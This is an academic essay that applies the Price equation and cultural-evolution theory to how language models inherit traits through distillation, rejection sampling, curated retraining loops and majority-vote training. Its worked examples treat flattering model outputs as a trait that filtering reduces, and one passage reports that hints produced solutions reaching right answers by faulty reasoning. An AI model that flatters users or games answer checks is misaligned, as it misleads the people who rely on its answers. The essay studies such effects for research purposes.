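Influence scores and retraining both depend on how the student behaves after training, so as measures of cultural fitness they are open to Lewens's objection. Token shares avoid it because, like the bars of music in Price's example, they can be counted without knowing what the student is like. If a teacher wrote half the text and the student learned nothing from it, the teacher's weight is still one half, and the lack of resemblance is counted in the transmission term. On this view, the uneven effects in Tang and Yen's mixtures reflect transmission and don't make the shares wrong.

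Lewens allows for this by letting people who use the cultural equation either accept a looser idea of fitness or keep the strict one for cases where contribution and resemblance can be told apart. Distillation on labelled text seems to be such a case, and a clearer one than most human learning, because nobody records how much a child hears from each person. But the selection term then no longer measures influence in the everyday sense. It gives full credit even to a teacher the student ignored, as it did to Oswald, and only a control student can show whether the student copied the others.

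The reply fails when the tokens can't be assigned to teachers. Web pages used in pretraining include unlabelled text written by models. Even developers who know which models wrote it may not know how much came from each, and would have to estimate the amounts from style or from the student's behaviour. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar approach to identify a teacher, comparing how probable each candidate's outputs are for the student and for an earlier model from the same lineage. That may be useful to an auditor, but it infers which model was the teacher from the student's resemblance to it.

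The same source doesn't say which model to credit when one model rewrites another's answers before training. If we assigned credit by counting tokens, only the rewriter would get any. Tang and Yen had three other models rewrite their teachers' answers, and in every combination of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student remained more harm-avoidant than the harm-accepting teacher's. The choice of rewriter also affected the students. When Qwen2.5-7B learned from the neutral teacher's answers, its rate of harm avoidance fell by 14.5 points if Ministral-8B had rewritten them and rose by 18.6 points if Granite had.

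On-policy distillation is the hardest case, because the student writes all the text and the teacher only scores it, so the teacher's share of the tokens is zero. Yet Tang and Yen found that scores alone could pass on a teacher's attitude to harm. Developers could compare several scoring teachers by counting the tokens each one scored, but there is no obvious way to convert tokens scored into tokens written. Weighting each token by the size of its score wouldn't help, because a teacher that the student already resembled would give scores near zero and get almost no weight, which would again make resemblance part of fitness.

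### A fundamental law of cultural evolution?

Baravalle and Luque (2022), in *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory*, think much more highly of the cultural equation than Lewens does. They regard a version of it as the fundamental law of the field and compare it to Newton's second law, which also has almost no empirical content until other laws specify the forces. They value the equation as a guide to where researchers should look for causes.

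MacCallum and colleagues ran an experiment with computer-generated tunes, in which a program recombined and mutated the tunes that listeners favoured. The tunes' appeal rose for 500 to 600 generations and then stopped rising. The Price equation splits such a change into selection and transmission, so either both terms had fallen to zero or they were cancelling each other out. The researchers found that selection was probably as strong as before, so they looked for something in transmission that opposed it. They concluded that recombination was breaking up the combinations that listeners liked. The equation couldn't identify this cause, but it helped the researchers work out what to look for.

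Baravalle and Luque acknowledge in a footnote that if influence depends on whether learners acquire the same variant, El Mouden and colleagues' model doesn't really separate selection from transmission. They set this aside as a question of empirical sufficiency, meaning whether researchers can measure and distinguish the causes in practice. This response seems too hasty for the Simon and Oswald example, where we know everything that happened and still can't say whose offspring the later inventors are. It is more convincing for distillation on labelled text, where developers can choose a rule for counting contributions before they train the student.

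Newton's second law becomes informative when another law, such as the law of gravitation, gives the force independently of the motion to be explained. The Price equation similarly needs a rule that assigns cultural fitness independently of the students' traits. Without one, an analyst can move part of a change from the selection term to the transmission term by choosing different weights.

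## Content, prestige and conformist biases, and where each enters the equation

In unbiased copying, a learner's chance of adopting a variant equals that variant's share of the population. If 60% of the singers in a village perform one version of a song and 40% perform another, a newcomer has a 60% chance of learning the first version. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* helped found the mathematical study of culture, described several ways people depart from this baseline.

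A newcomer with a content bias would favour whichever version was catchier or easier to remember. Prestige and conformist biases depend instead on context, meaning who uses a variant and how many people use it. A newcomer with a prestige bias would favour the version sung by the most respected singers, and one with a conformist bias would learn the first version more than 60% of the time. Researchers call a preference for rare variants novelty bias. *Conformity bias in the cultural transmission of music sampling traditions* mentions some evidence of conformity in the rhythms of Japanese enka songs, and of novelty bias in the dissonant intervals of Western classical music.

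Guided variation differs from all three biases because it starts after the learner has copied a practice. For example, a cook learns a soup recipe, tries it with more salt, prefers the result and makes it that way from then on. The next learner copies the saltier soup. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, describes Boyd and Richerson's model of guided variation as having two separate parts, with individual trial and error producing the new practice and imitation then spreading it unchanged.

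### Hard cases

Luck can look like bias. Even if learners pick their teachers at random, some singers will end up with more learners than others, and if those singers happen to perform simpler songs, the selection term won't be zero. Baravalle and Luque cite a remedy from Okasha, which splits each singer's cultural fitness c into the value we would expect from the singer's characteristics, c*, and a chance deviation, δ:

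cov(c, z) = cov(c*, z) + cov(δ, z).

The first part is selection in the strict sense, and the second is drift, the effect of chance. In unbiased copying, c* is the same for everybody, so the first part is zero. But researchers can observe only c in a single generation, so they need repeated runs or many generations to estimate c*.

Copying a prestigious person isn't always prestige bias. Suppose a girl learns her songs from the most admired singer in the region, who is also her aunt and next-door neighbor. The aunt gains a learner either way, so the selection term is the same as if the girl had chosen her for her fame. To find out whether fame mattered, we would need to know whom the girl would have copied if her aunt had been obscure.

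Conformity is easily confused with content bias, since a variant may be common because people like it. Morin gives salty food as an example of a widely shared taste. If nine households in ten salt their food and 99 newcomers in 100 take up the habit, the newcomers may be following the majority or their own taste. A town where most people eat unsalted food would distinguish the two explanations, because conformists who moved there would tend to give up salt.

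Some learning fits neither category. Morin describes taking advice on pop music from a friend called Ann, except about hip-hop, where Ann seems biased, and Korean pop, where Morin wants a second opinion. How far Morin trusts Ann depends on both who she is and what she recommends. Morin therefore treats prestige as one cue that people weigh with others. On Morin's reading, Boyd, Richerson and their colleague Joseph Henrich usually mean a simple rule that makes people copy the prestigious and ignore other information. Morin's main counterexample to this stronger view is that younger Renaissance portrait painters showed more sitters looking straight at the viewer than their elders had, despite the prestige of the famous painters before them.

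The boundary of guided variation is also blurred. One cook may forget how much salt a recipe needs and add what tastes right, changing the soup while learning it, while another may learn the recipe first and experiment afterwards. Comparing only the teacher's soup with the learner's can't show which happened. This matters little for the Price equation, because with cooks as the units, both changes enter the transmission term.

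### The unit decides the term

Researchers disagree about whether learning biases are a kind of selection. *Conformity bias in the cultural transmission of music sampling traditions* calls them both transmission biases and "selective forces". Baravalle and Luque think the choice is largely a convention, and compare it to meiotic drive, in which one version of a gene gets into more than the expected half of an animal's eggs or sperm. A biologist who counts animals will call this biased transmission, while one who counts eggs and sperm can call it selection. Baravalle and Luque themselves assign anything that modifies a variant to transmission, and anything that only makes variants more or less common to selection. That puts content, prestige and conformist biases under selection, and guided variation under transmission. But we can apply this rule only after deciding what to count.

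An invented example shows the effect of that decision. Anna and Ben each perform ten songs, of which six of Anna's and two of Ben's are simple. The trait z is the share of simple songs, so Anna scores 0.6, Ben scores 0.2, and their mean is 0.4. Anna has more prestige, so she attracts three learners and Ben attracts one. Simple songs are easier to remember, so Anna's learners each pick up four simple songs and one complex song, while Ben's learner picks up two simple songs and three complex ones. Ben's learner then simplifies one of the complex songs. The four learners score 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, an average of 0.75, so the mean has risen by 0.35.

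If we first treat the singers as the units, Anna's cultural fitness is 1.5 and Ben's is 0.5. If every learner had reproduced their teacher's mixture exactly, the learners' mean would have been 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the selection term is +0.10. Anna's learners score 0.2 above her and Ben's score 0.4 above him, so the transmission term is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = +0.25.

With the songs as the units, z is 1 for a simple song and 0 for a complex one. Eight of the original 20 songs are simple. The learners made 20 copies, 14 of them from simple songs, so the selection term is 14/20 − 8/20 = +0.30. One of the 20 copies changed from complex to simple, so the transmission term is 1/20 = +0.05.

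| Unit | Selection term | Transmission term | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | +0.10 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Song | +0.30 | +0.05 | +0.35 |

The two analyses classify 0.20 of the rise differently. This part occurred because learners picked up simple songs more readily than complex ones. It is transmission if we count singers, because learners differ from their teachers, and selection if we count songs, because some songs left more copies than others. In both analyses, the 0.10 due to Anna's popularity is selection and the 0.05 due to the altered song is transmission.

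The totals agree only because the singers all have equal-sized repertoires, and so do the learners. If Anna knew 30 songs, 18 of them simple, the average across singers would still be 0.4, but the average across songs would be 0.5. The two analyses would then account for different changes.

The same rule holds for models and their answers. Choosing a teacher model for its ranking is selection among models, while discarding some of its answers before training is selection among answers. If the Price equation is written with models as the units, however, the effect of discarding answers appears in the transmission term.

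Prestige affects the selection term only if prestigious people differ from others in the trait. Baravalle and Luque describe simulations by Gong and colleagues in which variants of a language spread through a population that included some unusually influential speakers. When no variant was more attractive than another, the influential speakers changed the variants' shares no more than chance did. When some variants were more attractive, the influential speakers sped up the spread of those variants if they had adopted them and delayed it if they had not.

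Conformist bias can be hard to classify as selection or transmission even after the unit is fixed. Suppose a learner hears five singers equally often, three of whom perform version A of a song, and adopts A because most of them do. We score A as 1 and the other version as 0. If each singer gets a fifth of the credit, the teachers average 0.6, the learner scores 1, and the rise of 0.4 is all transmission. If we credit only the three who sang A, the gap between learner and teachers disappears and the same 0.4 is selection. The advantage of equal credit is that we can assign it before hearing what the learner sings, so resemblance doesn't become part of fitness.

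Counting small units, such as performances rather than musicians, can make ancestry clearer. Two musicians may influence each other for years, so neither is simply the other's ancestor, but a later performance can't influence an earlier one. Nettle accepts that treating performances as the units solves this problem, but points out that a performance may owe something to nearly every earlier performance the singer has heard, and to films and world events. Nettle quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all. A student model's answers are an extreme case, because the student may have trained on millions of examples. We can identify which of a teacher's answers went into the training set, but can seldom trace a student's new answer to a few of them.

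### Tunes, drum patterns and urban legends

Three experiments on people have tried to separate choosing from altering, and the choice of unit affects what each one shows.

In MacCallum and colleagues' tune experiment, human taste affected the music only by determining which tunes reproduced. *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (Imperial College London, 2012) describes DarwinTunes, a program that kept a population of 100 eight-second loops of sound, starting with random noises. About 7,000 website users listened to batches of 20 loops and gave each loop one of five ratings, ranging from strong dislike to love. The program paired up the ten best loops in a batch and mixed the musical elements of each pair to make 20 new loops, which replaced the original 20.

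With loops as the units, that procedure determines cultural fitness. If each of the five pairs had four offspring, and each parent is credited with half of each offspring, every loop in the top ten has a fitness of 2 within its batch and every other loop has a fitness of zero. The program mixed and mutated the loops at random, so the listeners' preferences could not enter the transmission term. The loops had been through 2,513 generations by the time the researchers published. In a separate test, volunteers who didn't know how old the loops were consistently preferred the more evolved ones.

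Ravignani, Delgado and Kirby (2016), in *Musical evolution in the lab exhibits rhythmic universals*, did the reverse and let people alter rhythms but not choose among them. They arranged 48 people without musical training in six chains of eight and told them to copy what they heard as closely as possible. The first person in each chain heard 32 drum patterns, each made of 12 hits with random timing and force, and tried to reproduce each pattern immediately after hearing it. After a practice round, the researchers recorded a second round and played the recordings to the next person, who didn't know that another participant had made them.

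The random patterns turned into something like music. By the last generation, the gaps between hits had settled into three typical lengths, and the most common ratio between neighbouring gaps was close to 1:1, as in a steady beat. Short motifs recurred across a participant's patterns. Ravignani and colleagues found all six rhythmic features that are common in music around the world, including a preference for beats in groups of two. Later participants also made smaller copying errors than earlier ones, so the patterns had become easier to learn.

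Each person in a chain except the last had one learner, and each pattern had one copy, so selection was zero among people and among patterns. Selection could still occur among motifs, because a motif that spread from one pattern to several others in the same chain left more copies than competing motifs. An analyst who treated motifs as the units would therefore find some selection, even though the experiment was designed to exclude it.

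The participants had grown up hearing music, which might explain why their errors made the sequences more musical. Ravignani and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue against it because the six chains developed clearly different rhythms, and because similar structure emerged in an earlier experiment with non-musical sequences. The differences between chains are evidence against a single remembered style, but less clearly against a general familiarity with steady beats and repetition. Ravignani and colleagues say that repeating the experiment in other cultures would help settle the matter.

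Selection and biased copying each produced recognizably musical sounds without the other. Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, objected that the tune experiment was designed on the assumption that alterations are rare and random, and that the importance of selection in the result depends on that assumption. Musicians often alter what they learn, and in consistent directions. Claidière and colleagues compared the tunes with artificial languages that acquired basic properties of real ones as people passed them on without any selection. They didn't deny that selection matters, but called for studies of its strength relative to biased copying.

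Eriksson and Coultas came closer to such a study in their 2014 work on urban legends, because they found that people favoured disgusting content both when choosing stories and when retelling them. Eriksson and Coultas call both effects cultural selection. Nettle finds this confusing, because the difference between the story a person received and the one they produced is transmission.

That is correct if stories are the units. If the units are details within a story, a reteller who keeps the maggots and forgets the weather has selected among them, and Eriksson and Coultas's wording makes sense. Details the reteller invents fit neither description, since they have no parent. Baravalle and Luque note that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith added a third term to the Price equation for cases such as migration, where members of the new generation have no ancestors in the old one, and that this term could also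 cover invented material.

### One tendency in both terms

The taste for disgusting stories affected both what people read and how they retold it. Cultural attraction theorists, including Sperber, Claidière and Morin, take such cases to suggest that the distinction between choosing and altering doesn't match any division in the mind. They hold that many traditions last because they suit human minds and people readily rebuild them after distortion, so a tradition can be stable even if it is seldom copied exactly.

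Their broader objection, as Morin argues, is that the same mental process can preserve one piece of culture and transform another. Memory that keeps an appealing legend intact may badly distort a less appealing one. Scholars have found that a large proportion of the errors in medieval manuscripts began as copyists' attempts to correct the text. A monk who met an odd word would write what he thought the author had meant, which repaired an earlier mistake if he was right and introduced a new one if he was wrong. Boyd and Richerson's model of guided variation doesn't allow for one process doing both, because in it individual thinking creates novelty and imitation preserves it.

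Morin compares biased transmission to a photocopier that makes every copy a little too dark. After enough copies of copies, the page is black, and from then on the machine seems to work perfectly. As an invented example, suppose each copy closes a tenth of the remaining distance to black. A page that is 20% dark comes out 28% dark, a 90% page comes out at 91%, and a black page stays black. The transmission term falls from 8 points to 1 and then to zero, although the machine has not changed. The errors in Ravignani and colleagues' chains may have shrunk for the same reason. A transmission term of zero can therefore mean either that learners have no bias or that the material already matches their bias.

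Morin credits Alberto Acerbi and Alex Mesoudi with a further difficulty about the portraits. If the units are portraits, the trend was due to selection, because painters copied the successful ones, which tended to have a direct gaze. But it was due to transmission if the units are painters, since each one took over an older painter's style and used the direct gaze more. Morin finds this worrying because a hypothesis about what people did shouldn't be true at one level of description and false at another.

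One reply is that the Price equation is bookkeeping and doesn't list causes. Okasha and Otsuka call it a statistical identity whose terms have a causal meaning only under substantive assumptions about what causes what. A household can likewise sort its spending by shop or by family member and get the same total, but neither breakdown explains why anyone bought anything. On this view, it is unsurprising that a single taste appears in both terms, or that changing the unit moves part of its effect from one to the other.

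The reply defends the equation but concedes much of what attraction theorists argue. Nobody can infer the strength of a mental tendency from the size of one term. The equation also cannot settle a dispute that Morin reports. Henrich and Boyd argued that selective imitation always overcomes alterations in copying, but the alterations were stronger in Nettle's simulation of prestigious singers with difficult songs. The simulation shows that the outcome depends on the conditions, and experiments would have to establish how often conditions like Nettle's occur.

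The split is still useful for deciding where to intervene, provided the units match the intervention. Someone who wanted fewer disgusting legends in circulation could stop readers from choosing their own stories. This would remove selection among stories, but people would still make the stories they received more disgusting. The same can happen in distillation if developers use one model both to filter a teacher's answers and to initialise the student. If that model favours long answers, it may keep too many of them as the filter and then lengthen them further as the student. Replacing the filter would correct only the first effect.

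## Rejection sampling and output filtering as selection or transmission

Rejection sampling means generating several outputs and training only on those that pass a test. The test may compare an answer with an answer key, run a program to see whether it works, or use a second model's score. Where no answer key exists, some developers keep the outputs that match the model's most common answer. The outputs can come from a separate teacher or from an earlier version of the student. In either case, the filtering can count as selection or as transmission in the Price equation.

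### From STaR to current pipelines

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used rejection sampling to improve a language model's reasoning with its own writing. They started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and repeated four steps:

1. Show the model about ten worked examples, then have it write out its reasoning and an answer for every question in a large set.
2. Keep the reasoning wherever the final answer matches the answer key.
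3. For each question the model got wrong, give it the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there. If the new attempt succeeds, keep it and delete the hint from the prompt.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and return to the first step with the result.

On a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5%, about the same as a model 30 times larger trained to answer directly (73.0%).

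The hints are there because the model stops improving with filtering alone. A question that it never answers correctly adds nothing to the training data, however often it comes up. The model would not have written the hinted reasoning unaided, so this reasoning has no ancestor among the answers from the first step. It would fall under Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's third term, rather than really being a product of filtering.

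Gulcehre and colleagues introduced Reinforced Self-Training, or ReST, in 2023. According to the 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, ReST replaces the answer key with a learned score that stands in for human preferences. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) simplified the method by marking each solution as pass or fail. Their models wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems and learned from correct ones. The researchers gave the models no hints, because in early tests hints led to many more solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

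ReST continues training the previous round's model, while Singh and colleagues restarted from the base model each round. The two methods did about equally well on the programming problems used for training, but restarting gave better results on a different programming test. Restarting also makes the process a purer case of cultural inheritance, because each round influences the next only through the filtered text. In a distillation experiment, Singh and colleagues found that a small model did better when fine-tuned on a larger model's filtered solutions than on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

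*Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes ReST as common in post-training, and adds a safeguard against lucky guesses. Its method finds sequences of actions, such as searching and then answering, that reliably earn good rewards, and keeps the best attempt that follows one of them. The pipeline in *ReST-RL* (2025) combines filtering with reinforcement learning. In each round, the model samples solutions and a filter selects some by reward. The model then writes new continuations from the opening parts of the selected solutions, and reinforcement learning trains it on the scores of those continuations rather than training it to reproduce the selected solutions.

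### Why easy questions take over

Filtering with an answer key gives all correct answers equal weight, but it keeps more answers to questions the model gets right more often. For example, if a model wrote 32 answers to each of two questions, and got the easy one right 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, the filter would keep about 29 answers to the easy question and about 3 to the hard one. The easy question's share of the data would rise from 50% to 90%.

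With outputs as the units, this is a selection term of +0.40 for the trait "answers the easy question", although the test doesn't measure difficulty. Other features of answers to easy questions will spread too. If those answers are short, the student will be trained mostly on short answers.

Singh and colleagues limited the imbalance by keeping at most ten solutions per problem. In the invented case, that would leave about ten easy answers and three hard ones, so the easy question would still supply about 76% of the data. A cap also can't help with problems the model never solves. In one of their comparisons, the model produced a correct solution for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 problems, so the rest contributed no data.

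### An equation with two levels

To follow teachers and their outputs together, we can apply the Price equation a second time, inside the transmission term. Let c be a teacher's cultural fitness, counted by how many of its outputs survive the filter, and let z be its trait. Let w be the fitness of a single output relative to the average output of the same teacher, and y that output's trait. Then

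change in mean = cov(c, z) + E[c × cov(w, y)] + E[c × training change].

The first term measures selection between teachers. The second measures selection among each teacher's outputs, because its covariance is taken over one teacher's outputs at a time. The training change is the difference between the student's trait and the average trait of the filtered outputs it learned from. This term compares only averages, so it doesn't require tracing a student's answer back to particular training examples.

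Here is an invented example. Two teachers write 100 outputs each, and a filter removes half of the flattering ones.

| | Teacher A | Teacher B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering outputs before filtering | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Flattering outputs after filtering | 10 of 90 | 30 of 70 | 40 of 160 |
| Flattery rate before filtering | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Flattery rate after filtering | 11.1% | 42.9% | 25% |

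Suppose for now that the student reproduces the filtered data exactly, so that flattery falls by 15 percentage points. If the units are outputs, the whole drop is due to selection, because flattering outputs have a fitness of 0.625, all others have a fitness of 1.25, and no output changes.

With models as the units, A's fitness is 90/80, or 1.125, and B's is 0.875. If each teacher's surviving outputs had been flattering at that teacher's original rate, the average would have been 37.5%. Selection between teachers therefore accounts for 2.5 points of the drop. The other 12.5 points count as transmission, because the examples the student receives from each teacher are flattering less often than that teacher's original outputs.

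Counting outputs suits a developer who wants to know the filter's effect, since the student would have flattered at a rate of 40% without the filter. Counting models is better for questions about teachers, such as how much of B's flattery reaches its students. It is also the only option for an outsider who can test the models but has no access to the training data.

Suppose the student's base model is inclined to flatter, so the student ends up at 28% instead of 25%. The three terms are then −2.5, −12.5 and +3 points. That outsider, who can calculate only a total transmission term, will get −9.5 and may conclude that the base model reduces flattery when it increases it.

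The 2.5 points between teachers arose because B flattered more and so lost more outputs to the filter, not because anyone chose A over B. If a developer generated extra outputs until both teachers supplied equal numbers after filtering, this term would disappear and the student would flatter at 27%.

Some traits, such as calibration, belong to a whole model and not to any single answer. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, says that such accuracy-first training often harms calibration. To track that side effect with the Price equation, we would need a population of models rather than answers.

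### Filtering again and again

A student trained on filtered outputs can become the next teacher. The filter in the example halves the ratio of flattering to other outputs. If each student reproduces its data exactly and the same filter runs every round, flattery falls from 40% to 25%, then to 14.3% and 7.7%. Each drop is smaller than the last because fewer flattering outputs are left to remove.

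Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a more general form of this process. A model produces K outputs and a user picks one, as users of the image generator Midjourney pick from four pictures. The chance of picking an output is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, a number for how much users like it. The next model trains on the picks. As K grows without limit,

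new probability = old probability × e^r / E(e^r).

Dividing by the average, E(e^r), makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The halving filter has the same effect as a reward of 0 for ordinary outputs and log(1/2), or about −0.69, for flattering ones.

The multiplier e^r / E(e^r) is an output's cultural fitness. Putting it into the Price equation, with exact copying, gives the change in any trait z:

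change in mean = cov(e^r, z) / E(e^r).

Any trait that covaries with e^r shifts, even if raters don't reward it directly. Suppose raters reward only accuracy, with e^r equal to 3 for accurate answers and 1 for the rest. Half of the answers are accurate. Of these, 70% are long, compared with 40% of the inaccurate ones. Long answers then rise from 55% to 62.5% of the total after one round and 67% after two. Their share approaches 70% as inaccurate answers disappear, but goes no higher because length doesn't affect the reward among accurate answers. This is the trait hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues studied, but repeated over several generations. A filter may also fail to remove a trait that its test can't detect.

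Ferbach and colleagues proved that for any K of at least 2, the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward available at the start. The increase depends on the variance, as selection does in the Price equation. In the long run the variance disappears, and only outputs with the top reward survive. Retraining can reduce variety even without curation, but here the loss has a definite direction. With very large K, t rounds have the same effect as a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which the penalty for departing from the starting model has weight 1/t.

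Adding real data in every round limits the collapse. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r still ends up higher than it started. They also proved that the model stays within a fixed distance of its starting point if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, or less than a quarter with four candidates.

Their proofs about curation assume that each new model fits its training data perfectly, which makes the Price equation's term for change introduced by training zero. This assumption is unrealistic for a small student with a much larger teacher.

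### Two curators

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, analysed a loop in which a company filters outputs before training a model, the public shares some of the new model's outputs, and those return as training data. They assumed fixed preferences, perfect fitting and a shrinking share of original data. They proved that if the company and the public have the same favourite outputs, all other outputs disappear exponentially fast. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared favourites survive. If they have no favourites in common, only the company's survive, and the public only influences which of those remain.

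A further theorem shows that whenever the two sides' favourites differ, no loop of this kind can at once preserve what only one side likes, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting model.

The owner's advantage depends on how the public's choices feed back into training. The analysis sets the next model equal to the owner's curated distribution. If each round instead applied both sides' choices in full, with large pools, it would multiply an output's probability by e^(r_owner + r_public). The order of the two filters would then not matter, and the output with the highest combined reward would come to dominate.

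For example, say one output scores 2 with the owner and 0 with the public, a second scores 0 with the owner and 2 with the public, and a third scores 1.5 with both. By the theorem, the first output wins because it is the owner's favourite. If both sets of choices counted in full, the third output would win, although it is neither side's favourite.

When every output has to satisfy both curators, their weights multiply. The same group, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied what happens when each output has to satisfy only one. For every pick, chance decides which reward applies: r₁ with probability q, or r₂ with probability 1 − q. With large pools, an output's probability is multiplied by

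q × e^(r₁)/E(e^(r₁)) + (1 − q) × e^(r₂)/E(e^(r₂)).

The weights now add, and dividing by the two averages protects rare outputs. If the first curator likes few outputs, E(e^(r₁)) is low, so each of those outputs gets a bigger boost. In the extreme case, each curator picks only one kind of output and the two kinds differ. The first kind's share is then q after one round and stays there.

Falahati and colleagues proved that both kinds survive if the two rewards favour clearly separate groups of outputs and all other outputs lose share in every round. As the groups become more distinct, the first group's long-run share approaches q. In the simplest case, this matches a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a compromise from game theory that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, each raised to the power of its weight.

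The condition on outside outputs is demanding. With the three invented outputs above and q at one half, if the two favourites are equally common and the compromise is rare, the compromise becomes about 7% more common in the next round, which breaks the condition. The proof applies to curators who disagree sharply and have no acceptable middle ground.

### When tastes change and models interact

Users may come to like what models show them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents this as a preference that moves part of the way towards the model's average output in each round. The paper proves that when the model trains only on curated outputs, any output with features of its own can displace all others if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' preferences.

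They also proved that with enough reference data, meaning fresh data from a fixed source, the loop reaches the same end state from every starting point. Their condition never allows synthetic data to exceed a sixth of the total, even if users choose almost at random, and it allows much less when users are selective. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so a loop with more synthetic data might still converge.

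Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that train on each other's outputs. They proved that the system settles if both models receive enough real data, and calculated how a little more curated data would then change each model's reward. The extra data shifts one model's parameters, which also changes the other model, whose outputs then return to the first as training data. The combined effect can lower the reward that the curators wanted to raise.

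These proofs don't require perfect fitting, but they assume that each model's training error is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which is generally not true of neural networks. In the paper's worked example of a reversal, a text model and an image model learn from each other, and each trip around the loop multiplies part of any deviation from the stable point by about −1.64. Deviations therefore grow, and retraining wouldn't reach the stable point where the reversal is supposed to happen. The example shows that the formula can give a negative answer, but it doesn't show that a system that settles down would show a reversal.

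### What happened in experiments

Most of the experiments used small image generators, which take less computation to retrain repeatedly than language models. Ferbach and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500. When they rewarded images that a classifier identified as planes, the model came to generate mostly planes.

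Ferbach and colleagues then used the classifier's confidence as the reward, whatever class it chose. The class shares became steadily more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so class covaried with the reward. When they added two real photographs for every curated image, the shares stayed roughly even while the average reward still rose.

In their work on multiple rewards, Falahati and colleagues used the same set-up with rewards for different classes. They measured variety by entropy, which would be 2.30 if all ten classes were equally common. Entropy was 0.03 with one reward, 1.10 with two equally weighted rewards and 1.69 with five.

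Unequal weights gave much less protection. When one of two rewards had a weight of 0.3, entropy was only 0.04, so the minority class had almost vanished. The theory predicts that this class keeps about 30% if the rewards are well separated, which would give an entropy of 0.61. The rewards may have overlapped too much, or small errors in sampling and training may have built up. A developer who relies on a minority reward to preserve some behaviour should therefore check that the behaviour survives.

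Wei and colleagues started one run with users who preferred planes and another with users who preferred cats. Without real data, planes rose from about 10% of images to more than 95% in 20 rounds, and cats took over in the other run. But preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so the original preference kept more than four fifths of its weight. Fixed preferences would probably have produced much the same result.

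With 90% real data, the classes stayed close to equal in both runs. The theorem doesn't explain this stability, because the users were so selective that its condition would allow only about one synthetic image in ten billion. Wei and colleagues also chose real data to protect four classes. Each kept a share above 8% even when 67% of the training data was synthetic. When the real data was spread evenly over all ten classes, all four fell below 8% with only 50% synthetic data.

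The evidence for the owner's advantage is weaker in experiments with text. Falahati and colleagues had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learn from an owner and a public who preferred different response lengths. When the preferences conflicted, the average response length settled at around four words, while the public wanted five or six. The paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so the result could be either a compromise or a win for the owner.

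Zhang and colleagues trained two image generators on each other's outputs, one with a reward for warm colours and the other with a reward for cool ones. They then added 2,000 curated images to the warm model's 8,000 training images. This raised the warm model's reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered it in one setting where that share was larger.

They attribute the fall to the conflicting preferences. Under the two-level equation, this could happen if curation favours warm images within a model's output but also increases the cool model's share of the training data, so that selection between teachers outweighs selection among outputs. The extra images did increase the cool model's share, because real photographs fell from 50% to 40% of the total.

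In a final experiment, two small language models trained only on each other's data. One was meant to summarize long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts. Each got better at handling the other's kind of text, but its score on its own task hardly changed. The same could happen to a student whose flattery was filtered out of answers to coding questions. It might flatter less about code but as much as before about poems, so the measured change would depend on which prompts the developer used.

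## Majority-vote training as conformist learning

Many questions have no correctness test by which to filter a model's answers. A developer can instead ask the model the same question many times and take the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it as a way to answer questions, with no training involved. The model writes out its reasoning several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a program counts the final answers. Sound reasoning usually reaches the same right answer, while mistakes tend to produce many different wrong ones. Accuracy rose for four models on arithmetic and common-sense tests, and the first five or ten samples usually brought most of the gain. The paper also suggested fine-tuning models on data collected this way, so that a single attempt would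 be enough.

Majority-vote training treats the winning answer as if it were correct. One method uses the winning answers as pseudo-labels. Engineers keep the attempts that reached the winning answer and fine-tune the model, or a smaller one, to reproduce them. Another method uses the vote as a reward in reinforcement learning, where an attempt scores 1 if it agrees with the winning answer and 0 otherwise. Pseudo-labels usually come from a single round of voting, whereas in reinforcement learning the latest version of the model votes again at every step, so each vote influences the next.

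### A vote of three follows the conformist rule

In both methods an answer spreads because it is already common, which is conformist bias. Boyd and Richerson gave this bias a simple formula. If a variant's share of the population is p, its share among the next learners is

p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where D is the strength of the bias. With D = 0, people copy at random and the share stays the same. With a positive D, the factor 2p − 1 makes the share rise if it is above one half and fall if it is below. One way to reach the formula is to let each learner observe three people chosen at random. If two of the three have the variant, an unbiased learner adopts it with a probability of 2/3, and a conformist with a probability of 2/3 + D/3. At D = 1 the learner always follows the majority.

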